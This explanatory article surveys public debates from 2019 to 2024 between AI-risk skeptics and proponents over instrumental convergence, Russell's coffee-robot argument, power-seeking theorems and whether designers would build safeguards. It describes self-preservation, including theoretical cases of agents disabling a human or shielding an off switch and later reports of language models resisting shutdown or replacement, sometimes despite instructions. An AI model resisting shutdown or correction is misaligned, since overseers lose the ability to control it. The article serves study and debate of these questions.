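# Public debates between intelligence-explosion skeptics and AI risk proponents, 2019–2024

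## What was in dispute and where it was debated

Between 2019 and 2024, a fairly small group of AI researchers and commentators argued in public about whether advanced AI could escape human control and whether it might improve itself at runaway speed. The debates took place in Facebook comments, on podcasts and, in June 2023, at a Toronto concert hall. Skeptics doubted one or both dangers, while proponents held that the risk was real and needed immediate action. Participants often treated the two questions as one, although each needs its own argument.

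The idea of runaway improvement goes back to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than people can, and its successor could do the same again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Most writers now call such a machine a superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Good's argument leaves open how long each round of improvement would take. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI would pass from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff might last decades and a fast one weeks or days. A very fast takeoff is informally called "foom".

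An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. AI could pose one without an intelligence explosion. Suppose AI improves over forty years, about as fast as cars did, with human engineers doing all the improving. Companies that let it make their decisions beat companies that don't, armies and ministries follow, and eventually nobody is in a position to take the decisions back. An explosion could also happen without any loss of control. AI systems could redesign themselves over a single summer until they outthink every living scientist, with each new generation still doing what people ask and stopping when told to. Skeptics who refute an explosion therefore haven't ruled out a gradual loss of control, which proponents can make plausible without showing that anything will happen suddenly.

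### The encounters

The series began on 26 September 2019, when Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in *Scientific American*. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Facebook and a professor of computer science at New York University, and Zador was a professor of neuroscience at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. They argued that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. LeCun shared the article on Facebook, where other researchers began to object in the comments.

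| Date | Who took part | Format | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2019 | LeCun and Zador; Stuart Russell; Yoshua Bengio; several others | Comments under LeCun's Facebook post | Would a capable machine with a harmless goal turn on people, and could designers prevent it? |
| 15 June 2020 (published) | Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell | Podcast conversation, host Lucas Perry | The foundations and benefits of AI, and whether superintelligence would threaten humanity |
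| February 2021 | Russell (for), Melanie Mitchell (against) | Podcast debate, host Rudyard Griffiths | Whether trying to build "true AI" ranks among the gravest existential risks people now face |
| 22 June 2023 | Bengio and Max Tegmark (for), LeCun and Mitchell (against) | Munk Debate, live in Toronto, moderator Griffiths | "AI research and development poses an existential threat" |
| 2023 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Gary Marcus, Scott Aaronson | Podcast roundtable, host Coleman Hughes | "Will AI destroy us?" |
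| 15 August 2023 | George Hotz and Yudkowsky | Live online debate of about 90 minutes, moderator Dwarkesh Patel | Whether AI could surge past humanity, and whether the danger depends on a surge |
| 2024 | Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira | Recorded debate of two hours | How likely AI is to end in catastrophe |
| 18 December 2024 | "Roon" and Shapira | Podcast debate of an hour and three quarters | The same, with a member of OpenAI's staff |

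Russell, LeCun's main opponent in 2019, is a professor of computer science at Berkeley. He wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig, and his book *Human Compatible* makes the case for worrying about AI. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning, the method behind most current AI. He more or less chaired the Facebook thread, summing up each side and asking for replies, but in 2023 he argued for the motion in Toronto.

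Pinker is a Harvard psychologist who wrote *Enlightenment Now*. Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, took the skeptics' side twice. She first debated Russell in a podcast episode, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI announced on 9 February 2021 in *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021). Munk Debates' *Be it resolved* has the recording and the wording of the motion. Tegmark, a cosmologist and machine-learning researcher at MIT, was also president of the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that had hosted Pinker and Russell. According to the event listing, Munk Debates' *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he and Elon Musk had led that spring's open letter for a moratorium on large AI models.

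The later debaters came from a wider range of backgrounds. Hotz is a programmer who founded the self-driving company comma.ai. Yudkowsky has written about the dangers of superintelligence since the early 2000s and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Hanson is an economist who debated foom with Yudkowsky in 2008. Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, later continued that argument with Hanson. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira put his own probability of doom at around 50% and Hanson's at under 1%. Roon is the pseudonym of a member of OpenAI's technical staff, according to the *Doom Debates* podcast listing.

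The 2023 roundtable was the least like a debate between a skeptic and a proponent. Aaronson is a computer scientist, and Marcus is a cognitive scientist known for criticising deep learning. In *Will AI Destroy Us?*, Aaronson guessed that the host might have wanted three people with very different outlooks who all accept that AI could go catastrophically wrong. Aaronson sided sometimes with Marcus against Yudkowsky and sometimes with Yudkowsky against Marcus, depending on the topic.

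LeCun left Meta, Facebook's parent company, in late 2025, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). His start-up, AMI Labs, builds "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves. He thinks large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, are a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). His view of the danger has not softened, as *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports.

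The debaters discussed the intelligence explosion much less than existential risk. The Facebook thread, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, contains no argument about self-improvement. LeCun and Russell disputed what a very capable machine would do, however it became capable. In Toronto, Tegmark listed self-improvement among the powers of superhuman AI, according to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the film. But he also described three dangers that do not depend on it: AI whose goals differ from ours, people who use AI maliciously, and people who hand over control because machines outcompete them. Hotz and Yudkowsky came closer to Good's question, but Yudkowsky held that even a gradual advance could be fatal, according to Glasp's summary, *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence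 According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?* (2023).

The Munk Debate was the most formal of these events. Munk Debates, a Canadian charity, stages debates on a fixed motion, and the audience votes before and after. Each speaker gave a six-minute opening statement and then a three-minute rebuttal. Tegmark opened, followed by LeCun, Bengio and Mitchell, so the sides alternated. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) describes about 40 minutes of open discussion after the rebuttals, followed by closing statements. Countdown clocks ran throughout.

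The motion set no threshold for how probable or how soon a disaster must be to count as a threat. During the discussion, the moderator read out the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers both extinction and the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. Bengio had already used the term in that wide sense in his opening, when he said that people who survive but lose control over their future have also suffered an existential catastrophe. Mitchell mainly disputed the risk of extinction.

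### The terms

Most of the argument, and most of its vocabulary, concerned goals. An objective function is the quantity that engineers build or train a machine to maximize or minimize. For a machine steering a vehicle, it might be the squared distance from the planned path, and for a social media feed, the number of clicks. In the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), Russell traced the habit of taking the objective as given back to Aristotle, who observed that a doctor does not choose whether to heal. Russell saw the same gap in the modern theory of rational choice, because John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern required an agent's preferences to be consistent with one another but did not ask how the agent might rationally have arrived at them.

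Researchers often study such an agent in a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. An MDP specifies the situations the agent can be in, the actions it can take, the probability that each action leads to each next situation, and the reward that follows. Solving an MDP means finding the rule for choosing actions that yields the highest expected total reward. Anything the designer left out of the reward affects the solution only if it helps or hinders the agent in collecting that reward. Value alignment is the effort to address this problem by making a machine's goals match what people want.

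Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will share intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Elliot Olds, a commenter, brought it into the Facebook thread before any of the well-known researchers had replied. He wrote that a generally intelligent AI given the goal of making money on the stock market will resist being shut down, since it earns nothing while it is off, and will seek power, because power helps it earn more. Russell's version of the argument, about a robot sent to fetch coffee, became the famous one.

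The orthogonality thesis holds that high intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. It rules out only the inference that a sufficiently intelligent machine must be kind. The thesis is about what is possible, not about how likely anyone is to build a highly intelligent machine with a terrible goal.

In 2019, at least, skeptics and proponents mostly agreed on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals. Pinker told Russell that what you want and how to get it are "two logically independent questions". Zador and LeCun wrote in their article that intelligence supplies the means to a goal but not the goal. They argued that evolution gave animals a survival instinct but nobody need give one to a machine, so it will serve whatever goals people set. Proponents reached the opposite conclusion because they also accepted instrumental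 convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep itself running. If so, leaving out the survival instinct does not help. The two sides disagreed about whether such convergent goals would appear in real machines and whether designers could easily suppress them.

By 2023 the positions were less clear. Nobody used the word "orthogonality" in the Munk debate, but von Wendt, an opponent of LeCun and Mitchell, listed both in a table as rejecting the idea, LeCun on the grounds that intelligence is generally beneficial and Mitchell on the grounds that a superintelligence would understand what people really want. LeCun's entry is hard to reconcile with his 2019 article. He may have changed his mind or, perhaps more likely, the one-line entry does not capture what he meant.

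### Answered and unanswered points

After the Hotz debate, Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, complained that such events never isolate a disagreement, hear the rebuttal and decide whether it settles the matter before moving on. A simple test can partly make up for this afterwards. A point counts as answered if an opponent addressed its premises in the same exchange; later replies do not count. The answer can be weak, but repeating one's own conclusion or making a joke does not qualify. When Zador proposed special robots to protect people from other robots, Russell called the idea terrifying and supposed that the NRA, the American gun lobby, would approve. Bengio noticed that this was not an explicit reply and wrote out the argument he took to be behind it, so his reconstruction counts as the answer instead of Russell's joke.

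The test is harder to pass in some formats than in others. In Toronto each speaker had three minutes to rebut two opposing openings, twelve minutes of argument in all, and nobody could reply to the final closing statement. A point may have gone unanswered there only because time ran out. The Facebook commenters had no time limit and could reply the next day, so a point left unanswered there is somewhat better evidence that the other side had no answer ready. Skeptics also disagreed among themselves. LeCun expected superhuman machines and thought people would control them, while Mitchell did not expect them in the foreseeable future, so a good reply to one could fail to address the other.

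The records vary in quality. The Facebook thread survives in a text copy whose maker improved the formatting, fixed typos and offered to make edits for anyone quoted. The order of the comments doesn't reliably show who was replying to whom. LeCun asked at one point whether Russell meant him or Zador, and one of Russell's sharpest replies appears several comments below the remark it seems to answer. The Pinker–Russell transcript, which the institute edited "for style and clarity", covers nearly two hours, with about 40 minutes on existential risk. The 2021 debate is an audio recording.

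The Munk Debate is available as a film and as a 93-minute audio version, Munk Debates' *Be it Resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat* (2023). The written accounts are weaker. Video Highlight's summary misspells Munk as "Monk" and LeCun as "John Lacun", and it often omits who is speaking, so it can support a paraphrase of a speaker's argument but not a quotation. Von Wendt's post is more careful about names, but he favoured the motion and called himself "heavily biased". He also made at least one serious mistake, listing 10 to 50% as Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe. Bengio wrote in to say that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI.

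Griffiths also interviewed all four debaters before the event. The recordings make up Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, and The Hub published a transcript. The interviews are useful for learning what each speaker believed, but no opponent was present to respond, so the lack of a reply to a claim made only there doesn't show that opponents had no answer.

Of the later debates, the roundtable has a transcript, which Aaronson posted and GPT-4 helped produce. Shapira's *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* contains lightly edited highlights of the Hanson debate, not the full text. Shapira chose the highlights and added arguments he thought of after the debate, so Hanson had no chance to reply to them.

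## Whether a machine would seek survival or power

### Intelligence and the drive to dominate

The skeptics began with an argument from biology. In their Scientific American article, LeCun and Zador compared intelligence to horns and sharp claws, which help an animal survive but give it no urge to rule. They thought people connect intelligence with the urge to rule because humans, unlike machines, descend from often violent primates, among whom intelligence was a key to social dominance and so to leaving offspring.

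LeCun and Zador drew their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while males live more loosely and often fight, because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador concluded that seeking dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence, and added that even among humans, those who seek power are rarely the smartest.

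LeCun was still making this argument four years later. In an interview before the Munk Debate, transcribed by The Hub, he said that evolution had made humans hierarchical, as it had baboons and chimpanzees, but that orangutans "don't have any desire to dominate anybody". That goes further than his article, which says that male orangutans occasionally fight over females.

Pinker made a similar case in the 2020 Future of Life Institute conversation with Russell. He objected to the idea that any sufficiently intelligent system will want to dominate, which people often support by citing what humans did to the dodo or European colonists did to indigenous peoples. Pinker replied that intelligence and the desire to dominate occur together in humans because natural selection is a competition for scarce resources and mates. He argued that an engineer designing a machine for some purpose has no reason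 to include that desire.

This is a good argument against the view that intelligence automatically brings ambition. It is less reassuring about AI risk, because the skeptics did not show that natural selection is the only way a survival drive can arise. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and advanced AI, describes the optimists as holding that an intelligence that evolved in a distant galaxy might threaten humans, but one that humans built would not. That distinction is also less clear than it was in 2019, because language models learn from an enormous body of text written by humans, who evolved and care about status.

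Harm does not require a wish to dominate, either. Tegmark pointed out in his pre-debate interview that when humans drove other species extinct, this was usually a by-product of something else, such as cutting down a rainforest to make money. Pinker had complained to Russell that comparisons between humans and chimpanzees assume a smarter system will compete with people. In Tegmark's example, the loggers and the forest animals compete only because both need the trees.

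Russell told Pinker he knew of no serious thinker about existential risk who believed the problem was a will to dominance, and called the idea a straw man. He pointed instead to instrumental convergence, citing earlier papers by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Russell meant his coffee robot to show how an innocent goal could produce the behavior that evolution produced in primates.

### The coffee robot in numbers

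*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records a Facebook thread in which LeCun quoted Russell's remark to *Vanity Fair* that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. In the thread, Russell gave a more careful version of the argument. He described a toy Markov decision process in which an agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human has some probability, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell argued that the agent will "necessarily" press the button because doing so is part of the optimal solution, even though nobody has given it hatred, emotions or a survival instinct. He called this a simple mathematical observation.

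The mathematics is short enough to do in full. Let a delivered coffee be worth 1 and an undelivered one 0. If the robot leaves the human alone, the human switches it off with probability p, so the robot can expect 1 − p. Disabling the human removes that risk but may bring another: with probability q, other people retaliate and stop the robot before it delivers. Suppose also that the designers have built in a penalty of L for disabling a person. Disabling the human is then worth 1 − q − L, and it is the better choice whenever

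p > q + L.

| Version of the problem | p | q | L | Leave the human alone | Disable the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell: nothing matters but the coffee | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | **1.00** |
| Zador: other people retaliate | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0 | **0.99** | 0.95 |
| LeCun: the objective contains a safeguard | 0.01 | 0 | 0.1 | **0.99** | 0.90 |

Russell, Zador and LeCun were describing different problems, and each was right about his own. In Russell's MDP both q and L are zero, so even a slight risk of being switched off is enough to make preventing the switch-off optimal. Zador questioned whether switching off the human is optimal if q is not zero, since a robot that attacks people runs a considerable risk that they will hit back. LeCun's objection was about L, because he thought designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguard terms. Russell answered Zador sarcastically,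 asking whether 2 + 2 fails to equal 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. This was a fair defense of his own MDP, but it did not address Zador's question of whether the MDP resembles the world.

Still, Russell had won his point. LeCun had said publicly that robots would pose no such danger because nobody would build them with human drives. The robot in the table has no human drives in any row, yet it attacks in one of them. In the other two, something added from outside the task restrains it. LeCun implicitly accepted this when he said that building cars without brakes would lead to deaths, but that nobody would be so stupid as to leave the brakes out.

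Retaliation can restrain only a machine weak enough to be harmed by it, which Zador acknowledged by limiting his argument to robots that are not omnipotent. As machines become more capable, q falls toward zero unless something else keeps it up, such as the defensive machines that he and LeCun proposed. The penalty L does not depend on the robot's weakness, but it does depend on somebody writing it correctly, which became the main dispute between Russell and LeCun.

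Zador's next suggestion shows how a penalty that looks correct can fail to stop a robot from preventing its own shutdown. He wrote that an omnipotent robot would have endless ways of ensuring its survival without killing anyone, such as putting an impenetrable force field around the off switch. If the model includes this as a third option, the penalty for disabling people does not apply, because the force field hurts nobody, and the robot can expect the full value of 1 if nobody retaliates. With L at 0.1, the robot gets 0.99 for leaving things as they are, 0.90 for disabling the human and 1.00 for building the force field, so it builds the force field. Zador had shown that killing is unnecessary, but his alternative also prevents shutdown. Russell replied that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he was trying to avoid, and Zador did not come back to the point.

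### The remaining objections

LeCun's first reply was that once the robot has brought the coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears and its owner can turn it off. This is correct for a single cup, because after delivery the robot has no reward left to protect and so no reason to resist. But Russell's robot presses the button before delivery, and many goals, such as that of Olds's stock-market AI, are never completed.

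A long-running goal also changes the calculation. Suppose the robot is to bring n cups, one every morning, and that the human may switch it off for good before the first. Leaving the human alone is now worth n(1 − p), and disabling the human is worth n(1 − q) − L, so the robot disables the human whenever p > q + L/n. With a thousand mornings, p at 0.01, q at 0 and the same penalty of 0.1, leaving the human alone yields 990 cups and disabling the human yields 999.9. The penalty, ten times larger than necessary for one cup, is now a hundred times too small. Retaliation remains a better deterrent because it, too, would deprive the robot of every future cup. With q at 0.05 and no penalty, disabling the human is worth only 950. A designer can fix the problem by raising L along with n, or by forbidding the act outright, but must first notice that the length of the task matters. Nobody in the thread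 replied to LeCun's point about the finished errand, although Olds's example already contained most of an answer.

The same calculation applies to another of LeCun's claims, that instrumental subgoals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives". In an MDP, an instrumental goal is worth exactly what it adds to the expected reward. Staying switched on adds a hundredth of a cup when the robot has one cup to deliver, and ten cups when it has a thousand. LeCun's claim therefore holds only for small errands.

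LeCun again cited the orangutan as evidence, asking why non-social animals show no domination behavior if instrumental goals are strong. But an animal that lives alone has little to gain from ruling its neighbors, so a believer in instrumental convergence would not expect it to try. LeCun relied on instrumental goals himself when he wrote in the same thread that laws keep people in line by creating subgoals such as "don't steal" in anyone who wants to avoid punishment. Nobody pressed him on this, but he might answer that these subgoals are indeed the weaker kind, which is why he expected machines, whose objectives engineers can edit directly, to be easier to control than people.

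Zador suggested that the scenarios in which killing all humans is the optimal strategy are probably close to "a set of measure 0". A random draw will almost surely miss a set of measure zero, as a dart almost surely misses one exact point on a board. After Russell joked about 2 + 2, Zador compared the problem to finding an X and a Y that add up to 4. In this analogy, the killer robot is the answer X = 642, Y = −638, which he considered a solution but not a natural or likely one.

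The analogy has two weaknesses. First, every single pair of numbers that adds up to 4, including 2 and 2, has measure zero among all such pairs, so this property of one solution is little evidence by itself. The argument depends on the share of solutions that have the worrying feature. Second, Zador chose a very narrow feature, the killing of all humans, whereas Russell's robot had disabled one person near a switch. Plans that leave people unable to turn the machine off are a much larger group, which includes the force field. Russell did not reply to the improved analogy, and the thread moved on to Facebook's own objectives.

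Pinker objected that many complex systems do nothing to protect themselves. His iPhone takes no steps to stop him from dropping it into a toilet or letting its battery run down. A manufacturer could program a phone to whine and refuse orders as its power fell, but nobody would buy one. A bee dies when it stings because evolution programmed it to serve the colony. Pinker concluded that an intelligent system does not, by definition, have to maximize its own survival.

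Pinker was right about that, but he had described his opponents' claim as survival "at all costs", and their argument needs only a much weaker claim. If survival is only a means, a machine will give it up whenever doing so serves its goal better. The bee fits this description, since it dies defending the hive it exists to defend. The iPhone is irrelevant because it does not compare plans and choose the best one, so it has no means or ends. Pinker's remark about what customers will buy is a more serious point. People would reject a phone that whines, but they might happily pay for an assistant that always finishes the job, and a machine can become better at finishing jobs partly by becoming harder to interrupt. Russell replied to the general charge about dominance but did not address either example.

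### What the theorems added

When the thread appeared, Alexander Turner, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, was already trying to prove that instrumental convergence exists. Turner, Smith and colleagues published the result that December in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019) and later revised it. They cited the thread, Pinker and Mitchell for the possibility that people who worry about power-seeking machines are merely projecting human traits onto AI.

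They took a Markov decision process (MDP) and removed the reward, leaving only the states the agent can reach and the actions it can take in each. They then considered all the rewards a designer could add and asked how many would make a given action the best one. If most would, they say that optimal agents "tend to" take that action.

They also needed a definition of power, and chose the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a situation s, they defined it as

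POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where the average runs over many possible reward functions R. V* is the most reward an agent could collect starting from s. The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward the agent receives simply for starting where it does, and the fraction in front turns a total into an average per step. Suppose that the reward of each situation is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is switched off must stay in one situation forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can remain where it is or move to one other situation and stay there has a power of 2/3, because it can pick the larger of two random numbers. Having options is worth something even before anyone knows what the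 options are for.

The result on shutdown follows from swapping rewards. Suppose a machine can end up permanently switched off, in room A or in room B, and these outcomes have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Being switched off gets the 3 in only two of the six possible orders, so a machine that maximizes its long-run average reward avoids shutdown in the other four. With a hundred possible outcomes, it would accept shutdown in one case out of a hundred. The general proof uses similar swaps to pair reward functions. For every reward function that makes shutdown the best outcome, exchanging the rewards of shutdown and some other lasting outcome gives one that does not, so shutdown can never be best under a majority of them. Turner and colleagues illustrated this with Pac-Man. If the rules of the game stay the same but the score is replaced with some other reward, most replacements still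 make it optimal not to run into a ghost right away, since a dead player can reach only the "game over" screen.

The theorems in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" apply to optimal agents in finite Markov decision processes, but in complicated environments even superhuman learned behavior is rarely optimal. The shutdown result concerns agents that care about long-run average reward, or are at least very patient. The theorems also require the sets of options to be similar enough that one contains a copy of another. The paper acknowledges that it is not yet formally understood when one agent's power-seeking takes power away from others, which is the part that would matter to people.

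The word "most" also depends on counting every rearrangement of the rewards equally, but designers do not choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but added that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage bad power-seeking. LeCun's penalty is an attempt to find one, and the theorems do not rule out his success. Still, if nearly all the rewards one could write give a machine a reason to stay on, a designer who expects it to accept shutdown should be able to explain why this particular reward is an exception.

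Turner later reviewed the thread and found confusion on all sides, although he agreed more often with Russell and Bengio. He argued that the participants should have been debating how likely it is, given a particular environment and some beliefs about the machine's objective, that seeking power is optimal or that training produces power-seeking behavior. Russell's "necessarily" and Zador's "measure 0" are the two most extreme answers to that question, and neither man had specified the range of objectives he was talking about. Turner also thought that the skeptics' article raised a good question: if people choose the objective, why must it be one that rewards power?

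Two works extended the theorems in 2022. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, drops the requirement that the agent be optimal. It shows that agents tend to seek power if changing some setting can redirect them toward different outcomes, and if more of those outcomes require power than do not. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner predicted that, for most choices of reward, machines that learn will tend to seek power insofar as they optimize the reward they were trained on.

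### How large the bias is

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the same idea with decision theory and got a much weaker result. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he imagined a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are sampled randomly from all possible desires. He assumed that no outcome is more likely than another to satisfy her, and that learning how much she likes one outcome reveals nothing about how much she likes the others. He counts her rationality as biased toward an option if, when she has n options, her chance of choosing that one is greater than 1/n.

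In a single decision between two options, Sia's random desires are equally likely to favor either one, however the options are described. With three or more options, she is biased toward those that leave less to chance. In one illustration with three options, her chances of choosing them are 38%, 33% and 29%, rather than a third each. Her chance of choosing any given option is never below 25% with three options or 12.5% with four. Gallow found two other biases, one toward keeping her present desires and one toward choices that allow her more choices later. He found none toward survival, self-improvement or gathering resources, and concluded that the biases at best weakly support the view that superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe.

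Gallow and Turner differ partly because the goals they consider are about different things. Turner attached rewards to situations the machine can be in. A machine that stays on can usually reach many of them, so a preference for any one of them is a reason to avoid shutdown. Gallow's Sia can care about everything in the way the world goes, including which choice she makes, so her reasons for and against an option balance out in a one-off decision. When she faces a series of decisions, she tends to favor having more choices, which is fairly similar to Turner's result. Gallow warned against equating this tendency with one toward survival or power, though the two may overlap in particular decisions.

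Gallow also argued, without relying on random desires, that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him with his aims, but he won't try to become one because he values the money less than the time it would take. If Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, pausing to develop advanced technology or hoard resources would just delay the milk. The coffee arithmetic gives the same result. Survival is worth p to the robot, so it does nothing to protect itself if the drawbacks of doing so outweigh p. Proponents usually reply that such drawbacks shrink as a machine becomes more capable. Gallow thought this assumes too much about what the machine would count as a drawback.

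Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that convergence arguments need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, which their proponents had not supplied. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They therefore disagree with Gallow, whose calculations had supported goal preservation and few other items on the traditional list.

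Gallow's numbers should not reassure anyone too much. He was testing whether one can infer catastrophe while knowing almost nothing about a machine's desires, and he granted the random sampling only for the sake of argument. He noted that a machine trained to do a job might well want to do that job. Depending on the job, this could make resistance to shutdown less likely than he calculated, or much more likely.

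### Whether a trained machine has the goal at all

All of this assumes a machine that pursues an objective. Late in the Facebook thread, LeCun objected that essentially no AI system did so in 2019. He said that engineers train a system in advance to optimize an objective, and that it then carries out its task "with no regards to the objective", so it cannot spontaneously deviate to serve the objective better. Russell had argued that we can see the trouble with a more capable optimizer of a fixed objective without knowing how future systems will work. That is a fair point about machines that do optimize an objective, but nobody answered LeCun's claim that existing systems did not.

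Turner eventually reached a similar view. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he argued that reward in training mainly controls how strongly each example changes the network, and that researchers were wrong to assume the network comes to want reward. He regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on power-seeking theorems, and joked that two papers had made him an expert on irrelevant counting arguments. He remained worried about systems that people deliberately turn into agents and direct toward large-scale tasks. This exception matters because the coffee robot represents such a system.

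His complaint about counting also applies to later theorems. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar considered a trained agent in a situation it had never met, and assumed that training was equally likely to have produced any reward function that fits the agent's past. Since most of those functions favor staying on, they concluded that the agent would probably resist shutdown. The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the assumption in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). He imagines a person who has never seen an albino snake coming across someone else's, unattended. If the person has learned not to steal, they will walk away, and the number of other things they could do with the snake hardly affects the odds. Thorstad argues that trained systems also apply lessons from familiar cases to new ones, so a machine that has learned to honor ordinary requests to stop may well honor an unfamiliar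 one.

Thorstad also examines a theorem that the philosopher Elliott Thornley published in 2024. Thornley showed that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on will reliably prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. In the coffee example, this means setting L to zero. Thorstad objects that an agent that gives some weight to people's wishes would not be indifferent to tampering, and he compares such an agent to his dog. The dog would rather eat a disgusting thing he has found than leave it, but would rather drop it if told to.

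Russell's toy Markov decision process also leaves out the information in a shutdown request. Someone who reaches for the switch may have seen a danger the robot has missed, and a robot that cares about that danger should then be less inclined to continue. Russell's own research proposal, a machine that is unsure what people want, depends on the same effect. Thorstad admits that this reasoning does not apply to a machine that cares little about what people want. He objects that proponents have to argue separately that a machine would be like this, because it does not follow from the theorems.

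Whether machines have goals came up again in November 2024, when Yudkowsky talked for four hours with Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and computer scientist who created Mathematica. According to one listener's *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, Wolfram at first got stuck on what "wanting" means and whether the word treats machines as people, but later found a more abstract way to talk about systems that steer toward goals. *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), a blogger's account, likewise reports that the two men understood each other only by the fourth hour. Describing systems as steering toward goals avoids one dispute about anthropomorphism, because a thermostat steers a room toward a temperature and nobody thinks it has desires. The description leaves open whether a given trained system pursues any goal far enough into the future that being switched off would interfere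 with it.

### What trained models have done

In 2019 neither side could test its claims on a capable general-purpose system. By 2025 researchers could, and they reported that some leading language models act to avoid shutdown in some artificial settings, in a few cases even after being instructed to allow it. Thorstad accepts these findings but disputes how far they generalize. The most comprehensive study used a single task, on which the models could not do significant harm. One of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance that remained after explicit instructions. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models.

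These results partly support both sides. The models had a task to complete and, at first, no instruction to put shutdown ahead of it. Several resisted shutdown, although nobody had set out to give them a survival drive, which is roughly what Russell predicted. An instruction to permit shutdown then worked in most of the models, much as LeCun's safeguard term was supposed to. It did not work reliably in all of them, which would be a serious weakness in a safeguard. The comparison with LeCun's proposal is loose, however, because an instruction in plain language is not quite the same as a term in an objective function.

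Geoffrey Hinton drew a stronger conclusion from one such report, about a model that, by his account, had acted to avoid being replaced. "They want to survive like we do," he said, as quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026). The article's writer objected that the researchers had told the model to pursue its goal at all costs and had spelled out a way to escape. When she asked Hinton whether the model had a survival instinct, he began his answer with intelligent agents that can create subgoals. This is Russell's argument, and it does not require a survival instinct.

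The DeepMind researchers' findings do not fit Hinton's phrase well. According to Thorstad, the models also stopped resisting shutdown when they were told that a more capable system would replace them. A system that wanted to survive as people do should have found this alarming, whereas Russell's robot would have had no reason to resist if its replacement could fetch the coffee.

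## Whether designers would build in adequate safeguards

A penalty for harming people restrains the coffee robot only if somebody writes it well, and LeCun thought somebody obviously would. His argument, which Pinker also made, has three premises: nobody competent enough to build a very powerful machine would give it an open-ended goal without safeguards; any faults will show in time; and people will then be able to correct the machine's objective. Skeptics stated the first premise most colorfully, but it matters least, because a forgotten safeguard is no disaster if someone notices early and can fix it.

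### Cars, bridges and turbojets

In 2019, LeCun compared AI to cars, which he said nobody would be stupid enough to build without brakes. In the same thread, he recalled that early jetliners lost wings, early cars had no seat belts and roads once had no speed limits. He expected people to make mistakes with AI too, and to fix them.

By 2023 he preferred an analogy with the turbojet. In the pre-debate interview that The Hub transcribed, he said that asking how to make human-level AI safe is like asking in 1930 how to make turbojets safe, because nobody has invented the machine yet. He called AI safety "just another engineering problem", though a difficult one. He said that if it proved insoluble, people would not build the machine, just as they gave up on the nuclear-powered cars and rockets of the 1950s.

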